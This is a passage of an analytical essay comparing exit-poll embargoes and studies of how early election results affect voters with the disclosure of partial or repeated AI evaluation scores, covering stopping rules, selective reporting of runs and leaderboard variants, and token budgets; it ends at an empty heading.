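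Some critics suspected the vote count instead. Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee wrote to the pollsters in January 2005, citing Steven Freeman of the University of Pennsylvania, who had calculated the probability of a gap that large at below 1 in 1,000. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the count was false or one candidate's voters were more willing to answer the poll. The pollsters had compared precincts by voting equipment and found similar polling errors for touch screens, optical scanners and punch cards, and larger ones for old mechanical machines. That pattern is hard to reconcile with rigged electronic machines.

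The bias did not fade as the day went on. Interviewers phoned in their results three times, and the firms published the average error of the state polls after each call:

| Interviews included | Average overstatement of Kerry's margin | States where the overstatement exceeded one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to shortly before noon, local time | 5.2 points | 19 |
| Up to late afternoon | 5.3 points | 22 |
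| Up to the last hour of voting | 5.0 points | 26 |

The completed poll was therefore about as wrong as the midday one. The additional interviews reduced sampling error, so the same bias was clear in more states. Estimates based only on pre-election surveys were closer to the result than the exit poll, overstating Kerry's margin by 2.0 points on average.

Keeping the midday numbers secret would have prevented the afternoon rumours of a Kerry victory, but it would not have improved the poll. No NEP member called a race wrongly that night because the firms and the networks used the poll cautiously. The firms projected a winner from a sample only if the lead was at least 2.6 times its standard error, and in close races they and the networks waited for a significant number of real votes.

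### Inside the quarantine

On 19 January 2005, the day the firms' evaluation came out, the NEP announced its first plan, which was to hold future exit poll data longer, until 6 p.m. Eastern time. Sheldon Gawiser of NBC, who chaired the NEP's steering committee, accepted that this would complicate planning election night coverage but thought it would limit the mischief outsiders could do with the data, according to TVWeek's *NEP to Hold Exit-Polling Data Until 6 p.m* (2005).

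By the 2006 midterms the pool had replaced this plan with a quarantine that ended at 5 p.m. The quarantine lets a few specialists study the figures for hours while everyone else waits. Under a blanket delay, every newsroom would have had to interpret them in a hurry at 6 p.m.

Time magazine described the arrangements just before the quarantine was first used. Twelve pollsters, representing the six member organisations, would spend election day in one room at a location the NEP kept secret. Three polling experts chosen by the NEP would watch them. The pollsters could see the incoming data over a secured connection but could not use mobile phones, laptops or any other link to the outside. Even the heads of the networks' news divisions would not know the numbers until 5 p.m.

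Andrew Beaujon reported in *Exit poll data will be examined in 'quarantine room'* that in 2012 the representatives entered a room without telephone or internet access at 11 a.m., about when the first interviews of the day arrive, and spent six hours there. Their job was to examine the data and prepare to explain it. At 5 p.m. Eastern time they could start sending figures to their organisations, while interviewers, especially on the West Coast, were still collecting more.

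From that moment the rule depends on trust. The NEP could not stop a pollster from phoning someone else at 5 p.m., and it had no control over the data once they reached the newsrooms, which is when Time magazine expected any leaks to come. The networks may report general findings immediately, but they may not report who is ahead in a state until its polls close. On the evening of the 2026 midterms, for example, CBS News presented its exit poll page as a look at what was on voters' minds as they voted. According to Benton, the networks extended the restriction to social media in 2012, barring their staff from tweeting early figures or retweeting someone else's.

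The quarantine ends at 5 p.m. Eastern time, six hours before polls close in California. During those six hours, only a promise keeps the state's exit poll figures private.

### The record since 2006

In the first test, members of the pool's governing committee reported no mass leaks before 5 p.m., according to TVWeek's *TV News Passes Exit-Polling Test* (2006). They were judging their own system, but a leak as large as the one in 2004 would have been hard to hide.

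The early figures were as hard to interpret under the quarantine as before it. When Gawiser got his first briefing after the quarantine ended, the data leaned so heavily towards the Democrats that he suspected either a big Democratic wave or a big problem with the poll, and "wasn't sure which". The poll showed an unexpected 18-point gap in Pennsylvania. A Fox News analyst told viewers that the numbers were unreliable, and the head of CNN's American channel said that the early ones had to be discounted. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that night. But experts had studied the early data for six hours in a sealed room without establishing how accurate it was, and the pool expected to need several weeks to find out.

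Leaks after 5 p.m. are harder to count, since there appears to be no public tally. They also do less damage, because by then the figures include midday interviews, the first eastern polls are about to close, and official counts will soon follow.

After 2016, AP and Fox worked separately from the rest of the consortium and ran their own survey. By 2022 the NEP consisted of ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC. Its contractor, Edison Research, still promised that year to release nothing that characterised the outcome of a race until all the polls in the state had closed (*Exit Poll Frequently Asked Questions*, 2022). SSRS then bought Edison, which had been the pool's only exit pollster since 2003. In 2025 all six organisations worked together for the first time since 2016 (Jennifer Agiesta, *What to know about exit polls and how they've changed*). For the 2026 midterms, SSRS (2026) listed the six and the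 cable channel MS Now as partners in its Voter Poll, with the BBC and the Wall Street Journal also reporting the results.

The 5 p.m. embargo remained in place after the change, and ABC News also said that it would not project a winner before a state's last scheduled closing time. Neither ABC's description of the 2026 rules nor SSRS's description of the 2026 poll mentions a sealed room. The members have publicly confirmed the embargo but not the room, which they may still use.

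A sealed room would also protect a smaller share of the data now. In 2025 SSRS began collecting answers on 22 October, almost two weeks before election day. Until the room opens at 11 a.m. on election day, the confidentiality of those answers depends on the contractor and its staff.

### Why the rule holds

The quarantine cut the number of people with access to early data from hundreds to 12. Three monitors can watch a group that small, and a leak would have few suspects. Because one contractor processes all the data, the pool can shut off the only official source of early figures with one instruction.

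The members' commercial interests also favor secrecy. They pay for the poll together and get the results at the same time, so none of them loses a scoop by keeping the results secret. Subscribers to an earlier consortium, Voter News Service, agreed by contract to keep survey results secret until the "vast majority" of a state's polls had closed, which also ensured that none of them gained a competitive edge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Media Mull Their Rush to Judgment*. The networks could no longer compete to see the data first, but they could still compete over how to interpret it. In 1994 one network stopped waiting for the consortium's projections and made its own, and its ratings soared, as Tauzin told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

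AI developers lack this common interest, because each tests its own model and a good early score may help it attract customers or investors before its rivals do. The networks comply with their embargo because it benefits all of them, but an embargo on developers' scores would need a penalty or a contract to enforce it.

The analysts also give up their phones for only six hours, and they all know when they will get them back. The news would be worth little to them the next morning, so the pool does not have to keep anyone quiet for long.

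Finally, none of the analysts in the room can change the votes the poll measures. A campaign with the same data could try, by sending more volunteers to bring out its supporters. In 2006 the pool sold the data to news organisations on election day but made politicians wait a week, Time reported. An AI developer is more like the campaign than the analysts. It has a stake in the result, and while testing continues it can still retrain the model, add safeguards or move the release date. A quarantine usually couldn't keep the figures from the developer either, because the developer produces them.

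## Experiments on what early results do to people who have not yet voted

Bans and quarantines are based partly on the belief that voters who know how a race is going behave differently from those who don't. People who see early figures might stay home because the race looks decided, or be drawn towards the apparent winner. The Canadian court in *Bryan* upheld a ban although it had almost no measurements of either effect. Researchers have since found better evidence, mostly from elections in which a time difference or a faulty machine meant that some people voted after the results were out.

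### Why an early figure might change what a voter does

A single vote changes the outcome only if the race is otherwise tied or one vote short. A person who cares only about the outcome should therefore vote if the benefit of winning, multiplied by the chance of casting the deciding vote, outweighs the time and effort of voting. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) applies this reasoning to late voters. If an exit poll shows that the race is over, their chance of being decisive drops to about zero, and even a little effort is reason enough to stay home. If it shows a very close race, more of them should turn out. The theory is poor at explaining why millions of people vote in national elections, where that chance is always tiny, but here it only has to predict whether turnout rises or falls.

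Andersen and Jensen (2010), in *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout*, work through a small case in which N people all want a proposal to pass and it needs M votes. Passing is worth 1 to each of them. Each knows their own cost of voting, which is negative for people who enjoy it. Without an exit poll, each person votes if their cost is below a cut-off c, which equals the chance that exactly M − 1 of the others vote:

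c = C(N − 1, M − 1) × F(c)^(M − 1) × (1 − F(c))^(N − M)

Here F(c) is the probability that a person's cost is below c, and C(N − 1, M − 1) is the number of ways to pick M − 1 voters from the other N − 1.

Suppose there are two supporters, one vote is enough, and the burden of voting is spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5, where a negative burden means that a person enjoys voting. Supporters then vote if their burden is below 0.5, so each votes half the time and the proposal passes 75% of the time. Now suppose an exit poll reveals the early votes, and the quarter of people who enjoy voting go early. Everyone else waits, hoping that the other supporter's vote will make theirs unnecessary. If the poll shows one vote, the other supporter stays home. If it shows none, both are more willing to vote than they were without a poll, and the cut-off rises to 0.6. The proposal now passes about 80% of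 the time, although the average number of votes falls slightly, from 1 to 0.95.

In this example the poll changes behaviour before anyone publishes it, which makes real cases harder to interpret. On 7 June 2009, Danes voted on whether a first-born daughter should inherit the throne ahead of her brothers. The change needed the support of 40% of all eligible voters. That afternoon a television channel published an exit poll predicting 37.9%. Turnout then rose, and final support was 45.1%. Some commentators concluded that the exit poll had saved the proposal. Andersen and Jensen reply that some of the late voters may have been waiting for the poll and would have voted even without one.

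Swiss referendums offer broader evidence that close polls raise turnout. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2017), in *Polls, the Press, and Political Participation*, found that closer votes had higher turnout only when there were pre-election polls. Close polls also raised turnout more in cantons whose newspapers reported them.

The bandwagon effect, voting for the apparent winner, needs a different explanation because it does nothing for a voter's own favourite. Some people may enjoy being on the winning side, and others may treat a lead as a sign that the candidate is good. The effect can also work through turnout, when nobody switches but the leader's supporters become more willing to vote. Backing the candidate who is behind is called the underdog effect.

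Both reactions can occur in the same election. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, asked about 1,000 Poles how they planned to vote a month before the 2019 parliamentary election, and afterwards how they had voted. Those who switched to a leading party tended to know less about politics, and those who switched to a trailing party tended to care more about fairness. Experiments with simulated elections in the United States and the EU supported both findings. If similar numbers of voters switch in each direction, the totals hardly change, so a stable total is weak evidence that nobody reacted. These voters were reacting to ordinary opinion polls, but research on exit polls has the same problem.

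### The unsettled American evidence

American networks have often announced election results while the West was still voting. Morton and colleagues review attempts to measure the effect on western voters. Studies of the 1964 election found almost no effect, and a study of 1968 found none. Results were mixed for 1980, when NBC called the election early. One study found some evidence that the coverage lowered turnout, but critics considered this kind of survey data unreliable.

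Delli Carpini used district voting records instead. His *Scooping the Voters?* reports a small drop in turnout and a somewhat larger loss of votes for Democratic candidates for president and Congress. He notes that other researchers, using different assumptions and data, reached different conclusions. There were also stories of westerners leaving the queue when they heard the news. According to ILSR's *American Voice 2004*, Jack Shafer of Slate argued that nobody had substantiated these stories, even though CBS had assigned reporters to look for the missing voters.

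The announcement's effect is hard to measure because nobody knows how the West would have voted that evening without it. Other races on the ballot also gave Westerners a reason to vote even with the presidency decided.

California's 2008 presidential primary allowed a better comparison, because the state required some small precincts to vote entirely by post while voters elsewhere could choose when to vote. Morton and colleagues report that the postal precincts gave fewer votes to Barack Obama, the front-runner. This fits a bandwagon effect. They also report that these precincts gave more votes to candidates who had withdrawn before election day. This suggests that late information helped people who voted later avoid wasting votes on candidates who had already quit.

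### French territories that voted after the result

French presidential elections provide a cleaner test, partly because nothing else is on the ballot. Until 2005, all of France voted on a Sunday, including territories in the Americas and the Pacific that are hours behind Paris. At 8 p.m. Paris time, television channels announced estimates based on exit polls and early counts, usually within 0.3 points of each candidate's final share. It was then about 2 p.m. in the American territories and 9 a.m. in French Polynesia. These western territories had about 1.5% of the electorate and could almost never change the result.

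In a reform that took effect in 2005, the French government moved voting to Saturday, ahead of the mainland, in French Polynesia, Guadeloupe, Martinique, French Guiana, and Saint Pierre and Miquelon.

Morton and colleagues compared these five territories with four to the east of the mainland, which had always voted without knowing the result. Average turnout rose from 55% in 2002 to 64% in 2007 in the east, and from 46% to 65% in the west. If western turnout would have risen as much as eastern turnout without the reform, then knowing the result had lowered western turnout by about 11 percentage points in the full calculation, or 10 using these rounded averages.

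The researchers then added the 96 departments of mainland France and all the presidential elections from 1981 to 2012. Their estimates depend on how much freedom the calculation gives each area to follow its own turnout trend:

| Comparison | Estimated fall in turnout from knowing the result |
|---|---|
| Eastern territories, 2002 and 2007 | 11 points |
| The same, leaving out the first round of 2002 | 9 points |
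| Eastern territories and mainland, 1981 to 2012, one shared trend | 6 points |
| The same, with separate trends for the west, the east and the mainland | 11 points |
| The same, with a separate trend for each department | 9 to 11 points |
| The same, giving more weight to departments with more voters | 14 to 18 points |

They left out the first round of 2002 because the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the second round. They also looked for effects where there should be none, and found no significant change when they pretended that the reform took place in 1994 or applied to the eastern territories.

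Parliamentary elections provided another check, because the mainland result does not decide who represents Martinique. Estimates that used the eastern territories as the comparison ranged from −2 to 4 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. This is reassuring, but with standard errors of 5 to 7 points, the check could have missed a moderate rise in western turnout that had nothing to do with exit polls. Adding the mainland and more elections reduced the standard error to 3 points and gave estimates between 1 and 3 points.

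The main weakness is that the result comes from only five territories and one change of date. Turnout rose everywhere in 2007, and anything else that drew unusually many western voters that year would look like an effect of the reform. Still, every version of the calculation shows a fall in turnout of at least 6 points, and the study is the best evidence that people stay home when they know the result.

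The evidence for a bandwagon effect is much weaker. For each round, Morton and colleagues compared the leader's margin in the rest of France with the same candidate's margin in each western territory. Before the reform, each extra point of lead in the rest of France was associated with a margin 1.18 points larger in the west. After the reform, each extra point was associated with a margin about 4 points smaller. They concluded that western voters had followed the announced winner before the reform.

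But only two elections, with two rounds each, took place after the reform, so the second figure depends on four national margins. Nicolas Sarkozy led both rounds in 2007 and François Hollande led both in 2012. Territories that preferred one of the two men could produce a steep slope without any bandwagon effect. The data also can't show whether voters switched candidates or the winner's supporters were more willing to turn out.

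Before 2005, western voters knew an almost exact result for nearly the whole country when they voted. Midday exit polls reveal far less, so the 11-point estimate does not apply to such polls.

### Foreign exit polls during the 2017 French election

Something closer to a real leak happened during the second round of the 2017 French presidential election, when Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls with unusual timing and confidence while people were still voting. In an early draft of *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections*, Alberto Grillo and Eva Raiber estimated that turnout fell by 3 to 4 points after publication. They acknowledged similar trends in previous elections, which suggests that part of the fall would have happened anyway.

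In the published version, Grillo and Raiber (2024) estimate the fall in turnout at 1.1 points. They compared how turnout changed over the day in each of the two rounds, then compared the difference between rounds with that in 2022. The fall was larger near the Belgian border, as one would expect if Belgian media caused it. The estimate shrank by about two-thirds between versions, so it should be treated with caution, and the smaller figure is safer to use. Grillo and Raiber also found suggestive evidence of a small underdog effect, which may have reduced the winner's margin by up to 1 point.

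### Brazilian voters still in the queue

In 2018, faulty fingerprint checks delayed voting in parts of Brazil. Polls closed at 5 p.m. local time, but anyone in the queue by then could still vote. Officials started releasing the count at 7 p.m. Brasília time, when polls closed in the westernmost time zone. In the first round of that year's presidential election, 8,548 of about 454,000 voting machines recorded their last vote after 7 p.m. By then the public knew that Jair Bolsonaro was far ahead, with almost 49% of the votes counted so far.

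Araújo and Gatto compared these late machines with the rest, adjusting for turnout, the length of the delay, the time zone, and voters' age, sex and education. Bolsonaro's share was 5.7 points higher on the late machines, while the shares of Fernando Haddad, in second place, and Ciro Gomes, in third, were 7.4 and 2.0 points lower. Lammers and colleagues describe the study as particularly strong evidence for a bandwagon effect. Some of the difference could be tactical voting, since supporters of a candidate with no chance may choose between the other two.

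The second round removed that possibility because only Bolsonaro and Haddad were left. On the roughly 1,000 machines that closed late, Bolsonaro gained 11.8 points and Haddad lost 12.1. The share of blank and spoiled votes barely changed, which suggests that people switched candidates rather than casting blank or spoiled votes. The study provides little evidence on whether early results keep people at home, because everyone in the queue had already made the trip.

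The result does not seem to come from hours of queuing making people angry with the established parties and pushing them towards Bolsonaro, who campaigned against the system. Araújo and Gatto checked this with machines that closed late but before 7 p.m., and Bolsonaro did slightly worse on those. An existing preference for the right does not explain the result either, because the areas with late machines had leaned more towards Haddad's party in 2014.

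The size of the effect is a harder problem. The machines shuffle the order of votes to keep them secret, so nobody knows how many people voted after 7 p.m. on each one. An average machine serves 323 registered voters, and with turnout near 79% it records about 255 votes. About 30 of those voters would have to switch to Bolsonaro to raise his share by 11.8 points. If one late voter in four switched, about 120 people, nearly half of the machine's voters, would have had to vote after 7 p.m. That seems high for people left in a queue at the end of the day, so some unmeasured difference between the places probably accounts for part of the gap, which makes the size of the effect less credible than its direction.

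### Conflicting results from India

Before its ban, India allowed the media to publish exit polls between the phases of an election. In *Learning from Exit Polls in Sequential Elections*, Patnam studied the 2004 general election by comparing people who lived near each other but voted at different times because a boundary between polling phases separated them. The later voters were 20% more likely to vote for parties that the exit polls had shown making substantial gains.

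In Patnam's model, voters are unsure how good each party is and treat the exit poll as evidence. They combine it with their earlier beliefs, and rely on it more when it seems precise. A party that everyone expected to lead gains nothing from a poll that confirms its lead, because only a surprise gives people a reason to change their minds. Learning from evidence is a more respectable motive than following the crowd. A weakness of comparing earlier and later voters is that the later ones also saw about another week of campaigning, and parties could have used the exit polls to decide where to campaign.

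*Voting for the Underdog or Jumping on the Bandwagon?* (Chatterjee and Kamal, 2019) uses the ban to test whether exit polls affect later voters. In a state that votes in a single day, an exit poll published that evening appears after everyone has voted, so the ban should matter only in states that vote in several phases. In general elections, the winning candidate's share rose by about 3.5 points more in the multi-phase states after the ban, while candidates in third place or below lost nearly 5. In state elections, the winner gained about 3 points. Chatterjee and Kamal infer that exit polls had been reducing front-runners' votes, an underdog effect. The version published in 2020 reaches the same conclusion.

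Their evidence has several gaps. The state results come from four states. Bihar was the only one that voted in several phases and the only one that voted just after the ban, so anything else that changed there would look like an effect of the ban. They also could not follow the same constituencies over time, because India had redrawn them in 2008.

The dates are also a problem for the general elections. The law took effect in February 2010, and Chatterjee and Kamal count elections after 2009 as coming after the ban. But Patnam describes a ban already in effect during the 2009 general election. If Patnam is right, one of their comparison elections was held under a ban. Their data also include only one general election that they count as coming after the ban, in 2014. The turnout results add to the doubt, since turnout rose by 4.7 points with the ban in state elections but did not clearly change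 in general elections.

The measure is also indirect, because Chatterjee and Kamal tracked each constituency's eventual winner, who may not have belonged to the party leading the exit polls. The two Indian studies may be compatible, since a party can make surprising gains while still trailing. Together with the bandwagon effect in Brazil and the slight underdog effect in France, they do not settle whether early results move votes toward the leader or the underdog. The evidence on turnout is more consistent, because people have less reason to vote once the race is clearly over.

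### Laboratory elections

In a laboratory, researchers can control what each voter knows. *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing in Voting Mechanisms* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) compared people voting at the same time with people voting one after another. Each group had three members, voting had a cost, and each person had some private information about the choices.

Voting in sequence combined the group's information better and on average produced more efficient outcomes, though the 2007 published version limits the efficiency advantage to some information conditions. Later voters gained at the expense of earlier ones, who bore more of the cost of voting. The last of three voters can see whether the first two have already decided the outcome and, if so, avoid that cost.

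Morton and colleagues recount that early voters took part more often than the theory predicted, and later voters abstained more often, sometimes even when their vote could have been decisive. But later voters did not disregard their own information to join the leader or help the underdog. With three voters, each person has a real chance of deciding the outcome, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of their size in a national election. Still, the experiment complicates the case for secrecy, because seeing early votes made the group's decision better informed while shifting the burden of voting onto those who went first.

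### Who could react to early AI results

In all of these elections, early numbers could do harm because they reached people who could still affect the result by voting. Most readers of an unfinished AI evaluation can't affect its result. For example, a customer who sees the score from half a test suite can't change the score on the other half.

Early scores could still affect decisions outside the test. A customer might sign a contract for a model that later tests show to be dangerous, or reject one that scored poorly because of weak elicitation. A rival developer might rush its own release. Investors might trade on a figure that later proves wrong. Patnam offers a rough parallel from India, where the main stock index fell by 213 points on 27 April 2004 after exit polls pointed to a hung parliament, and stayed fairly stable during the 2009 election until the results came out. She describes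 this pattern without claiming to prove its cause, and those investors were reacting to a likely change of government.

The developer most resembles a voter who has not yet voted, because it can still change the model after seeing early scores. Testers can also affect the final result. Under a tiered scheme like AISI's, a reassuring early score may lead them to skip slower tests that could have revealed a danger. Keeping the scores from the public would not stop developers or testers from reacting to them.

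None of these studies measured how customers, investors, rivals or developers respond to early results about an AI model, so a regulator could not use an 11-point fall in turnout in Martinique or French Polynesia to estimate the damage from a leaked test score.

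## What an unfinished or repeated measurement can show

A regulator that receives an early score needs to know how far the final score might differ from it. That depends partly on how many tasks are complete. The early score can also be misleading if the easy tasks finished first, if someone stopped testing at a convenient moment, or if other scores went unreported.

### When the short tasks finish first

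Suppose a suite contains 60 short tasks and 40 long ones, and the model solves 80% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones. If testers run the short tasks first, the partial score is 48 out of 60, or 80%. The long tasks add 8 successes, so the final score is 56 out of 100, or 56%. The partial score was 24 points too high, even though the testers made no mistakes and the model did not change.

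An exit poll that stops at noon has the same problem. Unlike pollsters, who can't change when people vote, testers can change the order of the tasks. After 60 tasks in random order, the score in this example would usually be within about 8 points of 56%. Testers could also start with a quarter of each kind of task, 15 short and 10 long, and expect 14 successes out of 25, which is again 56%.

Running tasks in random order helps less when they run at the same time, because the short ones still finish first. Successful attempts may also finish before failed ones. In some experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an attempt ended as soon as the model gave a fully correct answer, while a failing attempt could continue until it used up its budget of tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. In such a test, early scores based only on finished attempts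 would be too high.

An interim report can avoid the problem by including the unfinished tasks in the total. With 48 tasks solved, 12 failed and 40 still to come, the final score must lie between 48% and 88%. That range is wide, but it is correct whatever order the tasks are run in.

### Looking at the data more than once

Researchers often test for a difference at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. That rate holds for a single test at a planned time. Suppose a regulator compares a new model with its predecessor after each fifth of the tasks and acts on the first significant difference. If the two models are equally capable, the regulator will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time. This is lower than the 23% expected from five tests on separate data, because each comparison includes all the earlier results.

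Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the error grows and how strict each test must be to bring the total back to 5%:

| Planned looks | Chance of a false alarm when testing at 5% each time | Level for each look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

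The tester has to fix the number of looks in advance because the correct significance level depends on it. Pocock illustrated this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. He supposed five looks, one after about every 25 patients. At the first look, tumours had shrunk in 21% of patients on one combination and 45% on the other. By the third, the rates were almost equal, at 45% and 47%. At the last, they were 34% and 53%, a gap that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. That result would have been significant in an ordinary test, but it did not meet the 1.58% level required for five looks, and Pocock judged it interesting but inconclusive.

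Other rules are very strict at first and relax later, which suits data that fluctuate a lot early on. A trial of antipsychotic medication, *To continue or not to continue?*, planned three looks with significance levels of 0.21%, 1.05% and 2.5%. Such rules can require little extra data. In simulations for *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, one interim look under such a rule increased the maximum sample by at most 3.8%.

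Checking results repeatedly causes extra false alarms only when someone acts on the first result to cross the significance threshold. A regulator could therefore receive weekly figures without distorting the test if it decided beforehand which figures would make it intervene. It might reasonably choose a looser threshold than 5% if it feared missing a danger more than raising a false alarm, but it should know the error rate it is accepting.

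AI testers have begun to adopt stopping rules, mainly to save computing time. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues call for replacing fixed-size benchmarks with sequential tests that have stopping criteria. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which Pilditch describes in *Knowing When to Stop*. The tool keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that this method removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in an evaluation with 200 items and ten rounds. The method is more cautious with weak models, whose rare successes matter most. A rule that depends on precision also makes it harder for testers to stop just because they like the current score.

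### Choosing among repeated runs

An election happens once, but a developer can repeat an automated evaluation as often as it is willing to pay for the computing time. It could then report only its best result, which a losing party can't do.

Take a model that succeeds on 55% of tasks of a certain kind. Testers give it 40 of them, and the rules treat a score of 50% or more as dangerous. One run will wrongly fall below that line if the model solves 19 tasks or fewer, and the probability of this is

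P(X ≤ 19) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(40 − k), for k from 0 to 19, which equals 0.213.

A single run therefore falls below the line, and misses the danger, about 21% of the time. The chance that at least one of five independent runs falls below it is 1 − (1 − 0.213)^5, or about 70%, so a developer that reported only the lowest of the five would usually make this model look safe. The average of the five runs would fall below the line only about 7% of the time.

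These figures assume that every run draws new tasks, but testers tend to reuse a fixed set, which makes the runs more alike. Suppose the model always solves 16 of the 40 tasks, never solves 12, and solves each of the other 12 half the time. Its average is still 55%, but only those last 12 tasks can change the score. A single run now falls below the line about 7% of the time, and the lowest of five does so about 32% of the time. A developer therefore gains less from repeating the test on a fixed set. But if the 40 tasks happen to be unusually hard for this model, the score from every rerun will be too low, and so will the average.

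Real tests show the same pattern. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested AI agents in 12 combinations of model, software and settings, running each combination ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks. One model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Drawing 500 new tasks for each run would have given a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

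The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. It persisted at temperature 0, which should make a model always choose the most likely next token. Rounding and the way servers group requests still introduce small differences. In one example, two runs produced the same 93 tokens and then phrased the next step slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched more widely and solved the task.

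Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement would take 36. Simpler tests can be much steadier. *Jais 3* (2026) reports results for a family of Arabic-language models, with each model run three times on each benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The least stable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. Evaluations of dangerous abilities often combine long agent tasks with small task sets, so a regulator should expect their results to be among the noisier ones.

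### Reruns that change the test

A tester can also change the prompt, question format or scoring rule between runs, and each change gives another chance of getting a favorable score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks and found that question format alone could shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. Models scored 19.6 points better on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from a list. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the written ones. Elsewhere in the study, using a simple keyword method to spot refusals would have changed four of five exploratory findings, reversing some of them.

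Choosing the highest-scoring version of a model has a similar effect, because the top score tends to reflect luck as well as ability. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. Their remedy is to choose the best setup on some tasks and score it on others.

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. Developers could test several variants and publish only the best score. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069. The difference was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the two copies.

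LMArena, the site's operator, argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive. That is a good answer for a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes after release, but it doesn't help a regulator who must act on the first score. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and withdraw any of them midway. Once testing of a public model begins, however, it continues until the site can publish a score. Scores that rely on votes from before a model's release remain preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

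How much private selection inflates a score depends on how similar the variants are, just as the inflation from repeated runs depends on the tasks they share. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 related variants could require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Because outsiders usually don't know how many variants there were or how similar they are, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts a published lead could withstand under different assumptions about similarity. On one public leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads over the next model lacked statistical support even before any correction for selection.

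### Why an alarming result can settle more

An early result can establish that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a particular test network, but it can't establish that the model lacks one. A failed attempt is weaker evidence because poor elicitation may have hidden the ability.

A tight token budget can cause a large error. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in one set of cyber tests only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours with fewer than 30 million. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a tight budget cuts them off first, and even a finished suite may measure little beyond the short tasks.

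AISI also estimated the length of cyber task, in hours of skilled human work, that the leading models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. In earlier cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so there was no obvious point at which to stop raising it. Scores on the health test HealthBench, by contrast, stopped rising within the usual budget.

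The number of attempts matters in the same way. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on any one attempt. Forty independent attempts will all fail about 45% of the time, which may lead testers to conclude that the model can't do it. Someone who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. The "at least once" figure matters most if an attacker can easily retry, while a customer who needs reliable work will care more about how often all five attempts succeed.

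Even before the suite is complete, a partial count can show that a model has reached a threshold. In the example of 60 short and 40 long tasks, the model had solved 48 when the short ones ended. If the rules treated 45 solved tasks out of 100 as dangerous, the model had already reached that threshold, because later failures could not lower the count. This was true even though the partial score of 80% was a poor forecast of the final score.

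Exit polls lack this asymmetry. The error that favoured John Kerry in 2004 could favour the other side in another election. Officials can declare a winner before they finish counting if the remaining votes could not change the result, but a sample of voters never gives that certainty.

An alarming result can still be wrong. The model may have seen the answers during training, or its developer may have adjusted it to do well on those tasks. Even a secret test set slowly leaks information if developers keep receiving their scores on it. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk. A faulty scoring program can also count failures as successes, so testers should read the record of an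 alarming run before they report it.

Test conditions may be easier than real ones. In half of the main experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the model could submit up to 999 times and learned after each submission whether it was correct. This is realistic for an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked, but much less so for someone following a laboratory procedure, who may wait weeks to learn whether a step succeeded.

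Selection can also produce false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 45% will score at least 50% on a 40-task test in about 32% of single runs, but the highest of five independent runs will do so about 85% of the time. One verified success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but not that it succeeds half the time.

The asymmetry is also weaker for tests of what a model tends to do. Better prompts usually make a capable model look more capable, but they don't shift bias or sycophancy scores in a consistent direction. In Gringras's experiments, one way of splitting questions among several copies of a model lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score on the sycophancy test by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An early score on such a test could be too high or too low, as an exit poll can.

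### Registered plans and run logs

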